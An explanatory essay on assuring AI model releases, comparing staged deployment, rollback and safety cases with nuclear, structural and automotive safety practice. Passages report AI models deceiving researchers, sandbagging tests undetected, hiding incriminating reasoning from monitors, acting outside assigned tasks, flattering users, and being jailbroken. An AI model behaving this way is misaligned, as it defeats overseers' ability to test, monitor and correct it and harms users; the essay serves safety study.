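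Generic mitigations still require some diagnosis. For example, engineers might move traffic away from a data center without realizing that a new release caused its errors. Half an hour later, the same errors would appear in the next data center to receive the release. Teams also need practice. Mace warns that far too many teams discover during an outage that their rollback doesn't work.

Rollback suits online services partly because, in Google's experience, most incidents begin with a change to the software or its settings. Undoing the latest change is therefore likely to help even when nobody knows the cause. This is less reliable for AI models, which can become more dangerous without any change by the developer. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) pointed out that people may find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools long after its release. They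 also expected testing before release to miss some catastrophic risks. Some dangers arise only when a model interacts with other systems or is targeted by determined attackers, some take time to develop, and a deceptive model might behave well until testing is over.

Borrowing from cybersecurity, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers prepare in advance, monitor their models, act on what they find, and then repair the model and learn from the incident. They listed five kinds of correction:

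- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- filtering outputs or removing features
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down

In one scenario, a company raises the number of requests users can make per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It can do this without first identifying the culprits, but by then their campaign has already begun.

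O'Brien and colleagues proposed these corrections as a supplement to testing before release. The preparations they describe include identifying threats and deciding what should trigger a response. Their plan requires the developer to control access, so it doesn't cover models that anyone can download. In July 2026, legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the act would require companies to keep the ability to switch off, slow down or pause their models.

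### A safety case that depends on response time

A developer could follow all five steps without stating how much risk remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same practices could support a definite claim. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer guards against this by training the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and banning suspicious users. The developer then claims that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, T, which might be a number of deaths per year.

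To support the claim, the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests that experts wrote. The developer records how many answers each member gets and how long it takes. A separate team estimates how much time an attacker would lose to bans.

These times go into a risk model. Let a be the number of attempts expected per year, D the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after spending time t. The expected harm per year is

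R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The harm that the assistant adds is the difference between R with the protected assistant and R with no assistant at all. The safeguards reduce this difference by slowing attackers down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with the safeguards, r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests a user makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. Someone who needs 300 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected assistant would have them in 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, they reach the same chance of success only after 90 days, and many people would have given up by then.

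The developer can't rely on a single risk estimate, because after release far more people will look for weaknesses and share what they find. The red team therefore keeps working, and the developer updates the estimate. If the estimate is heading above the threshold T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a technique that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed T because novices need time to make use of the assistant, which leaves the developer about two months to notice the problem. However, the three months come from illustrative figures, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary.

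This part of the argument doesn't depend on knowing how attackers will get past the safeguards, so it works as a generic defense against new techniques. But the safety case also claims (C1) that the assistant can't add significant risk except by helping novices along one particular path. The only evidence for this completeness claim is experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous abilities. The red team, the risk model and the one-month response all cover only that path. If the experts have overlooked another danger, the estimated risk could stay below T while the real risk was far above it.

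Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when harm follows too quickly for the developer to respond. The UK's AI Security Institute, some of whose staff helped write the paper, presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible path and expects developers to revise such safety cases as threats change.

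Some of the evidence in the example has already weakened. Clymer and colleagues trust the tests partly because language models don't appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its researchers have since pushed a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to underperform deliberately in tests, and it did so undetected. This doesn't show that a model would do so unprompted, and it doesn't affect their other reason, that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that helping novices would advance.

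### What a trouble-free trial supports

A count of harmful sessions during a trial covers every kind of harm the developer notices, including kinds nobody listed, whereas Clymer's risk model covers one path to harm. The count is therefore the most direct evidence staged deployment offers about unlisted hazards.

If each session has the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm in n sessions is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so a developer who has seen no harm in n sessions can be 95 percent confident that p is no higher than about 3/n (the rule of three). After 300,000 harmless sessions, the upper limit is one in 100,000. If the full release brings 10 million sessions a day, that limit still allows an average of 100 harmful sessions a day.

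The table shows how long the developer would need to collect stronger evidence with 1 percent of that traffic.

| Harmless sessions | Days needed at 100,000 sessions a day | Harmful sessions a day still possible at full release |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 million | 30 | 10 |
| 30 million | 300 | 1 |
| 300 million | 3,000 | 0.1 |

A trial of a few weeks can therefore rule out common harms but not rare ones, and even the last row would be unacceptable for a serious enough harm. The developer could collect the evidence faster by admitting more people, but would also expose more people to the risk.

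The calculation assumes that the developer notices every harmful session. If monitoring detects only one in ten, 300,000 apparently harmless sessions are consistent with a rate of one in 10,000, or 1,000 harmful sessions a day. It also assumes that early users resemble later ones. Vetted businesses have little reason to misuse a model, but some people who gain access later will have one. Some dangers may also appear only at scale. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, points out that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome.

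The sessions may not be independent either, since thousands of people ask similar questions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when assessors suspect their test results are related, a growing record without failures can, under some assumptions, eventually reduce how confident they should be. One explanation is that a very long run without failures may mean that the tests keep repeating each other. The effect disappears if the assessors have reason to think that the software might contain no faults.

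*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should abandon its planned move. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily or miss a real danger. Salako and Muhammad find that when logs record only that the monitor made a mistake, and not which kind, assessors who try to use them conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Filters on AI models can fail in the same two ways, by blocking a harmless request or letting through a harmful one, so developers need to record the two kinds of error separately.

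Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, examine how fast a developer can responsibly expand, also using self-driving cars as their example. Showing with 95 percent confidence that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver would take 275 million miles without a death, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. They therefore ask only how likely the cars are to get through a given amount of future driving without an accident. The confidence horizon is how far the cars can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an accepted level, and each safe mile extends it. A larger fleet covers those miles sooner, so the developer can limit the risk by limiting the fleet's growth.

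Rushby's formula for the chance of a clean record can illustrate the idea. Suppose analysis gives a probability p of 0.9 that a system has no serious fault, and nobody knows the rate f at which a faulty one would fail. Before anyone uses it, the developer can be only 90 percent sure of a trouble-free first stage, because a faulty system might fail immediately. After n uses without a failure, the chance of another m is

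[p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ]

Even with the least favorable value of f, this is about 97 percent if the next stage is as long as all previous use combined, and about 93 percent if it is ten times as long. A developer who expands gradually therefore takes less risk at each stage than one who expands suddenly.

The result depends on the initial 90 percent. If p is zero, the formula guarantees nothing, however long the record. This is a serious problem for AI models, because developers don't expect them to be free of faults. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past its safeguards. A developer could claim instead that harm is very rare, but would need evidence from outside the trial. For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues report that 90 percent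 prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target would reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. Staged deployment can add to what a developer has learned through analysis, but is much less useful without that analysis.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a lecture on self-driving vehicles, raises a stronger objection. It argues that using an accident-free record to justify further testing puts other road users at undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. The speaker would rather base expansion on growing confidence in the whole safety case than on accumulated trouble-free miles. A trial may also harm people who never agreed to take part. This applies to AI models too, since the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker.

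### Four releases in 2025 and 2026

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete about five days after the release began, and OpenAI took more than half of that time to notice the problem.

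The rollback worked as a generic mitigation should, since OpenAI removed the update before it fully understood the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined to produce the behavior. But the small trial before the release had not revealed the problem. Users liked the update and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user feedback and test results. The trials used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have led OpenAI to approve the update too.

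The case is weak evidence about unlisted hazards because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the release, and its published guidelines for models discouraged it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI's account also includes no estimate of the harm users suffered before the rollback, and the rollback couldn't undo that harm.

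Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In terms of the 2023 framework, it had to shut the models down because it couldn't block only the barred users. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

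The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a widely used model quickly, but it isn't evidence about unlisted hazards, because Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks. It also isn't clear that the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all of them could reproduce the exploit. If so, attackers could have done the same with models that were still available. The eventual fix was a new filter specific to the reported technique. It blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless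 programming requests than before.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through more of the five steps. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, a level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its precautions to the dangers a model presents. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It began a phased release on September 3, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses received access first so they could fix vulnerabilities. Giving businesses this head start protects against a listed hazard, attackers finding security flaws, but monitoring could also reveal hazards that aren't listed.

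OpenAI monitors every external use in which Astra operates tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it found about half as many cases of serious misbehavior by Astra as by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also found that Astra can better control its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. If the monitors relied on that reasoning, they may have missed some misbehavior, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In separate tests, Astra was also better at staying within the limits of its tasks, so the improvement is probably at least partly real.

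The staged argument assumes that a model can do little harm before its release, but OpenAI's experience earlier in 2026 contradicts this. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and began isolating its test environments more strictly. A developer who counts only harm after release would leave out such an incident, even though its victims are outside the company.

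On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes cancel a valuable release because of test results, but these tests found problems of a kind that OpenAI was already looking for. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that tests can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training a model to do better on the tests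 that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove its cause.

### The objection that developers skip hazard analysis

AI developers and governments now discuss these decisions partly in terms of safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of AI risks, uses AI researchers' definitions of them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written by specialists in safety engineering and law, objects that the AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. According to the paper, the usual AI safety case argues that a model is safe to release because its developer has tested it and found no problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only part of the evidence.

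Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who has accepted the risk that remains. This work should start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. They recommend a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what the organization is doing about it. The GPT-4o case supports this recommendation. OpenAI's researchers knew about sycophancy but had no release test for it, and a log that linked each known hazard to a release test would have shown that the test was missing.

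The objection applies only partly to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Their developer begins with a defined danger and estimates how much the safeguards reduce it. But the developer is deciding how to release a finished model, so the case leaves out earlier decisions that could have made the model less dangerous, such as what data to train it on. Only expert judgment supports the claim that no other danger matters. However, the red team keeps working after the release, and Clymer and colleagues expect developers to revise the case when new risks appear, which is part of what Feakins and colleagues ask for.

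AI developers can also reply to the comparison with aircraft engines that they can't foresee hazards as well as engine makers can. O'Brien and colleagues agreed that designing out hazards is the best practice in engineering, but argued that AI models also need later defenses because their abilities and behavior are hard to predict even with testing. This is a good reason to monitor a model after its release, and a stronger reason to be cautious about releasing it at all. Developers should still list the hazards they can foresee.

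Feakins and colleagues accept that it isn't yet clear which hazardous events developers should identify. Their example, offered only as an illustration, starts from the claim that a frontier AI system will not lead to catastrophic impact and supports it by addressing two hazardous events. These are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The claim would follow only if no other event could be catastrophic. The example leaves out cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-6 Astra six months later.

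## Combining hazard analysis with barriers for what it misses

Some industries older than AI have rules that require both a hazard analysis and protection against whatever the analysis misses. Rule writers have to settle how much protection is enough, even though nobody can measure how much the analysis misses. Nuclear regulators, structural engineers and the automotive industry have settled this differently and have left the decision to different people.

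### Structuralists and rationalists

In the 1990s, American nuclear regulators began to rely more on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often each accident on a list would happen and adds up the results. PRA sometimes implied that a safety requirement did little good, while defense in depth, the use of successive levels of protection, seemed to require keeping it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote to the agency's chairman about this conflict in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). The committee complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". For example, regulators had been reluctant to set new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes, which separate radioactive cooling water from the steam that drives the turbine, because the tubes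 are part of a barrier.

The committee attached a paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers (1999), which divides supporters of defense in depth into structuralists and rationalists. For each barrier, structuralists ask what would happen if it failed, and they write the answers into regulations. Every plant must then have a containment and an emergency plan, even if it seems unlikely to need them. Structuralists consider a plant to have enough defense in depth when it meets the regulations.

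Rationalists start with numerical limits, such as a maximum frequency of core damage, and use PRA to check that the plant meets them. They then look at the uncertainties in the analysis, especially anything the model leaves out, and add layers of defense to compensate. They use engineering judgment only after they have taken the analysis as far as they can.

The committee pointed out that a rationalist could conceivably approve a plant without a containment if the estimated releases were low enough, but a structuralist never would. The containment's performance at Three Mile Island favors the structuralists. But Sorensen and colleagues also gave an example that favors the rationalists. In one kind of accident, high-pressure water from the reactor bursts into low-pressure pipes that run outside the containment, so radioactive material can escape without breaching the building. Regulators who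 considered one barrier at a time had not identified this accident, and analysts found it only when PRA let them study the plant as a whole.

Sorensen and colleagues offered two ways to combine the structuralist and rationalist views. The first makes defense in depth a supplement to risk analysis everywhere. The second keeps the structuralist view for the plant as a whole, with separate goals for preventing core damage and for containing it, and uses the rationalist view for the details. They called the second option pragmatic, partly because it fits the existing regulations. But they had little doubt that the first would eventually give the strongest theoretical foundation, once PRA could deal adequately with most of what matters in an accident.

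Fire protection is an example of applying the rationalist view to details. Estimates of how often a fire will damage the cables of several backup systems at once depend heavily on subjective guesses about how large fires will be and where they will start. The committee therefore recommended strict controls and regular inspections wherever such cables run close together. Fire analyses at the time also left out smoke entirely, so the committee suggested barriers to stop smoke from spreading and protection for sensitive equipment.

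Smoke was a known omission, though, so the engineers could choose a barrier knowing what it had to stop. The first option would be safe only if someone could show that PRA no longer left out anything important. The second option doesn't require showing that for the whole plant, so it is the better choice for hazards nobody has thought of.

### Justifying each layer

Sorensen and colleagues admitted that neither school had a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough defense in depth. Both ultimately depend on knowledgeable people discussing the risks and agreeing on what to require. The committee wanted something stricter and asked for a justification, "as quantitative as possible", that each measure is necessary and sufficient.

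It proposed limiting the uncertainty of a risk estimate as well as the estimate itself. Suppose the limit on large early releases of radioactive material is 10 per million reactor-years, the figure the committee used, and policymakers also require the upper end of the estimated range to stay below 15. Two designs have a best estimate of 6, but the range extends to 12 for the first and 20 for the second. The second design fails, and its engineers must add protection. If a stronger containment halves the chance that a core melt leads to a large release, the estimate falls to 3 and the upper end to 10, and the design passes.

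This rule is sensible for doubts that analysts can express in numbers. But an analysis that leaves out a whole hazard can still have a narrow range, so the omission may not trigger any extra protection. The committee suggested setting the limit low enough to allow for unquantified uncertainties, but it didn't say how low. For measures whose effect PRA can't calculate, such as smoke barriers, it accepted that regulators would have to prescribe what is necessary and sufficient.

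The committee also made clear that the limits are policy decisions. A second letter, the NRC's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities*, deals mainly with nuclear materials outside reactors. In it, the committee asked the agency's staff to develop options for balancing the different measures and to seek the views of experts and other interested people. Drouin and colleagues quote the committee's conclusion that how good each measure should be is largely "a value judgment".

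They also summarize a procedure that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, proposed in 2002 in a white paper called NEI 02-02:

1. The designers complete an initial design.
2. They assess its risks, using PRA, and change the design if it doesn't meet the risk limits.
3. They identify the key uncertainties.
4. They judge whether those uncertainties are acceptable. If so, the design is final.
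5. If not, they can introduce a risk management activity, monitor performance more closely, add safety margin, or add redundant or different equipment.
6. They judge the uncertainties again, and go back to the design and the PRA if they still aren't acceptable.

The procedure has a clear order and stopping point, but it works only for uncertainties that the designers identify in the third step. If they have overlooked a hazard, they may find every listed uncertainty acceptable and stop at the fourth step. The white paper also left the risk limits for others to define.

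### How the NRC treats gaps in a risk analysis

The NRC now uses the term completeness uncertainty for the doubt caused by risks missing from a PRA. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides it into known and unknown gaps. A plant may have no analysis of earthquakes, for instance, or of accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down. PRAs also typically leave out the effects of aging and organizational factors, because specialists don't agree on how to model them.

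Analysts can deal with a known gap by adding the missing part or by showing that it can't matter much. One way to show this is a bounding analysis, which checks that even the worst credible outcome would have a negligible effect. An outcome is credible if the relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. Suppose a PRA omits fires caused by earthquakes. If such a fire could at worst melt the core, and couldn't happen more than once in ten million years, it would account for at most 0.1 percent of a limit of one core melt in ten thousand years, so analysts could reasonably leave it out.

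Analysts can't find the worst case of a hazard they haven't thought of, so the guidance addresses unknown gaps through other methods, such as safety margins, and through monitoring and corrective action during operation. When staff review completeness uncertainty, they check whether the PRA's scope and detail are sufficient and whether the operator had good reasons for leaving things out. Reviewers therefore have a detailed method for known gaps, but for unknown ones they rely on margins and layers whose size doesn't depend on the analysis.

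The NRC was slow to define how many layers are enough. In a comment that the NRC published, the Nuclear Energy Institute noted that the commissioners had told the staff in March 2016 not to develop a formal definition of defense in depth or criteria for its adequacy. The institute objected that "factors" in the staff's draft of a revised guide might be too prescriptive. The NRC (2018) still added advice to the guide, which covers changes to existing plants, to help people interpret defense in depth consistently.

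The NRC went further in Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors, which it completed in March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The agency's regulations now define defense in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers that compensate for uncertainties. A plant must not rely exclusively on one layer, "no matter how robust".

Some commenters on the draft wanted the NRC to delete the separate requirement, or at least the ban on relying on a single feature. They argued that a designer who had already dealt with the uncertainties shouldn't need a second layer. The NRC (2026) refused. Its older rules create layers by requiring particular equipment for water-cooled reactors, while Part 53 lets designers choose their own methods. Without an explicit requirement, a designer could put everything into preventing accidents and nothing into limiting them. The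 agency did add the word "exclusively" to the ban, which makes clear that a part may have no backup as long as the safety analysis doesn't depend on it alone. Another commenter wanted the ban to cover design-basis accidents too, but the agency replied that those accidents have the narrower purpose of deciding what the safety equipment must be able to do.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the requirement because some new reactors rely on physical properties that make them safe without any equipment. It argues that an extra layer may add complexity to these reactors without materially changing the risk. The objection about complexity is reasonable, but the low risk estimate comes from the same analysis that the extra layer is meant to back up.

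Part 53 therefore requires at least two layers of defense, whatever the risk estimate. The applicant proposes how to meet the requirement, and the NRC judges whether the proposal is enough. One commenter wanted a special group of experts to study past incidents for signs of accidents that the agency doesn't normally consider. The NRC replied that this was outside the scope of the rule, but noted that its advisory committee reviews new applications and can point out accidents that others have missed.

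The licensing changes that the NRC proposed in July 2026 could shorten the list of accidents that designers must consider. The agency acknowledges that some events not covered by a specific regulation could drop out because they aren't "credible". But applicants for water-cooled reactors would still have to assume that a large amount of radioactive material had escaped into the containment, and show that the building and its safety systems could limit the release.

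### Removing one column at a time

Structural engineers similarly test buildings by assuming that part of the structure has already failed. The practice goes back to a collapse in London on May 16, 1968. A gas explosion in an 18th-floor kitchen at Ronan Point, a new 22-story apartment block, blew out the wall panels that supported the floors above. Those floors fell, and their weight brought down the ones below until a whole corner of the building had collapsed. Four people died. The tenant whose stove set off the explosion survived, which suggests that the damage was far out of proportion to its cause.

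In 1970, the British government changed its building regulations to require taller buildings to limit collapses that spread from a local failure. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, now include the same idea. The part on accidental loads, EN 1991-1-7, first published in 2006, offers two strategies. One starts from identified events, such as a truck hitting a column or a gas explosion. Engineers can prevent the event, shield the building from it or make the structure strong enough to withstand it. The other strategy limits how far a local failure can spread, whatever caused it.

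For apartment blocks and offices of five to fifteen stories, engineers can follow the second strategy by connecting the structure with horizontal and vertical ties of a set strength. Alternatively, they can use notional column removal, in which they check by calculation that the rest of the building would stand if one column were removed, and repeat the check for every other column. For buildings like Ronan Point, which have load-bearing walls instead of columns, they remove a section of wall.

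Some local damage is acceptable, up to a recommended limit of 15 percent of the floor area or 100 square meters, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent stories. If removing a column would cause more damage than this, engineers must treat it as a key element and design it to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square meter from any direction. On a column 3 meters tall and 40 centimeters wide, that pressure produces a sideways force of about 41 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of four metric tons.

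The engineer doesn't need to know what might destroy a column or how likely that is. Reviewers can also check the result, because the building either passes the calculation or doesn't. The committees that write the code recommend how much damage is acceptable, and each country can change the figures. Individual engineers have little say over how much protection is enough, whereas the designers of a nuclear plant can argue their case to the regulator.

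The test covers any cause but only one kind of damage. Engineers remove a single column and assume everything around it is intact, although an explosion strong enough to destroy one column would probably damage others. In 1995, a truck bomb outside the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City shattered one main column, two neighboring columns also failed, and about half the building collapsed. The test also doesn't represent a fire that weakens a whole floor, and it relies on sound construction. When workers took Ronan Point apart in 1986, they found gaps in the joints between panels where there should have been mortar. A calculation based on solid joints would have overestimated the building's strength.

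The fallback for key elements is less generic than it looks, because the figure of 34 kilonewtons per square meter comes from an estimate of the pressure in the Ronan Point explosion. Engineers design these columns for one past accident and hope the strength will help in others. For the tallest buildings and large grandstands, the code calls for a risk assessment that covers both foreseeable and unforeseeable hazards. Engineers can list the foreseeable hazards, but for the others they must rely on a method such as column removal.

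### Unknown scenarios on the road

A building stays in one place and has a few kinds of support, so engineers can test what happens when each one is lost. A self-driving car meets far more situations than anyone can list, and it can cause an accident even when nothing has broken. For example, low sun may hide a pedestrian from a camera that is working as designed. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards in driver assistance and automated driving.

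The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to shrink both hazardous groups. For known hazardous scenarios, it can change the design and test the result. For unknown ones, it drives on public roads, runs simulations and searches for difficult conditions until it has enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

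ISO 21448 doesn't set a number for this. The developer chooses and justifies a criterion, such as the car causing no more harm than a competent human driver, and then works out how much testing would show that the car meets it. An annex explains how to keep the amount of testing manageable by counting dangerous behavior instead of injuries.

Suppose a developer accepts one serious injury per 100 million hours from cars that brake hard for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind one time in ten, its driver fails to stop in one of ten such cases, and one collision in fifty causes a serious injury. One needless braking in 5,000 therefore causes a serious injury, so the developer can accept one needless braking every 20,000 hours. By the rule of three, 60,000 hours without needless braking would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than this. Showing the same from injury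 counts alone would take 300 million hours without a serious injury.

The developer doesn't have to know why the car might brake. The cause could be a shadow, a plastic bag or a reflection nobody has thought of. But the shortcut works only because the developer has named the dangerous behavior and can estimate how often it leads to injury. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the shortcut covers unknown scenarios that lead to a known hazard. If the car might do something dangerous that the developer hasn't named, nobody can estimate the three fractions, and the developer has to count injuries again.

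UL 4600, an American standard for fully autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, addresses the same problem after release. It requires the developer to write a safety case and gives long lists of topics to consider, so that developers benefit from hazards others have already found. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, tied to claims in the safety case. For example, a developer might claim that the car loses sight of a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second less than once in a million kilometers. If the fleet's records show a higher rate, the claim is false, whatever the reason, and the developer has to find out why and correct the car or the argument.

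The developer also chooses these thresholds, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. This is a weaker control than a regulator's limit, because the assessor can ask for better reasons but has no common figure to compare the thresholds with. The indicators also depend on what the cars record. If a car never detects a pedestrian, its log won't show the miss, so the developer needs another source, such as a second sensor or people who review samples of the video.

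A developer can also count how often the fleet has a dangerous encounter that matches nothing in the hazard analysis. This count keeps the evidence that Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category loses. If the cars have as many such encounters in their tenth million kilometers as in their first, the developer has good evidence that its list of hazards is still far from complete.

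## Eliminative argumentation and residual doubt

Engineers who use eliminative argumentation write down every reason they can find to doubt that a system is safe, and become more confident only as they remove those reasons. One reason is always that the hazard list may be incomplete, so they have to discuss unlisted hazards in the safety case. Regulators who require two layers of defense, and engineers who check that a building would stand without one of its columns, can prepare for unlisted hazards without that discussion.

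Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out the method in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and developed it over the next three years. They took the principle from Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticized scholars for merely collecting examples that agreed with a theory. Bacon thought a general rule gains support by holding where it might have failed. On this view, a successful test counts as evidence only if the engineers can name the doubt it removes.

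### Three ways to attack an argument

Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt, by the part of an argument they attack. The table gives examples for two simple arguments.

| Defeater | What it attacks | "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird" | "The software is reliable because it passed its tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | The software crashed for a customer last week |
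| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The engineers tested an older version |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Tweety is too young to fly | The tests covered only light use |

An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, software may work perfectly under heavy use, but tests under light use are a poor reason to think so.

Rushby's example of a system with three listed hazards, H1, H2 and H3, shows how rebutting and undercutting differ in a safety case. Discovering a fourth hazard that the system doesn't control rebuts the claim that the system is safe. If someone only suspects that there may be a fourth hazard, that undercuts the step from "we have controlled H1, H2 and H3" to "the system is safe". Engineers can therefore record the doubt before anyone has found a fourth hazard.

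### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as "i out of n", written i|n, where n is the number of doubts engineers have identified about the claim and i is the number they have eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, but it doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be true. Zero out of four means that the engineers haven't yet eliminated any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false. Two out of four differs from one out of two because it leaves two doubts instead of one.

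In one example, a program consists of four blocks of code, and each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that makes it fail whenever it runs. Before any testing, the chance that the program has no such error is already 0.999⁴, or about 99.6 percent. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises it to 99.9 percent. The Baconian measure goes from 0|4 to 3|4, which shows much more clearly what the test achieved and what still needs testing.

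Counting removed doubts can also hide progress. Suppose the doubt is that the software might fail in 15,000 random tests. Passing them all removes the doubt, so passing another 15,000 doesn't change the count. But by the rule of three, the second 15,000 halve the upper bound on the failure rate, from about one in 5,000 to one in 10,000. An engineer who wants credit for the extra tests has to make a stronger claim, which creates a new doubt for them to remove.

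### When the doubt is an unidentified hazard

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the method to the claim that the design of a medical device's keypad prevents mistakes in entering numbers. They identify three ways the design could cause mistakes: a user might press two keys at once, different users might read the markings differently, or one push might register twice. Dealing with all three doesn't establish the claim if the designers have overlooked a fourth, and *Eliminative Induction* records this possibility as an undercutting defeater.

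They don't develop that defeater further, but engineers could. Suppose the device is a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein. The engineers can't refute "there is a flaw we haven't identified" directly, so they divide it into narrower doubts that evidence could remove. The last four rows of the table come from this defeater.

| Reason for doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One push presses two keys | Tests of the key spacing | Eliminated |
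| Nurses read the markings differently | Expert review of the current design | Eliminated |
| One push registers twice | Electrical tests | Eliminated |
| The analysts searched carelessly | An established method and a second team | Eliminated |
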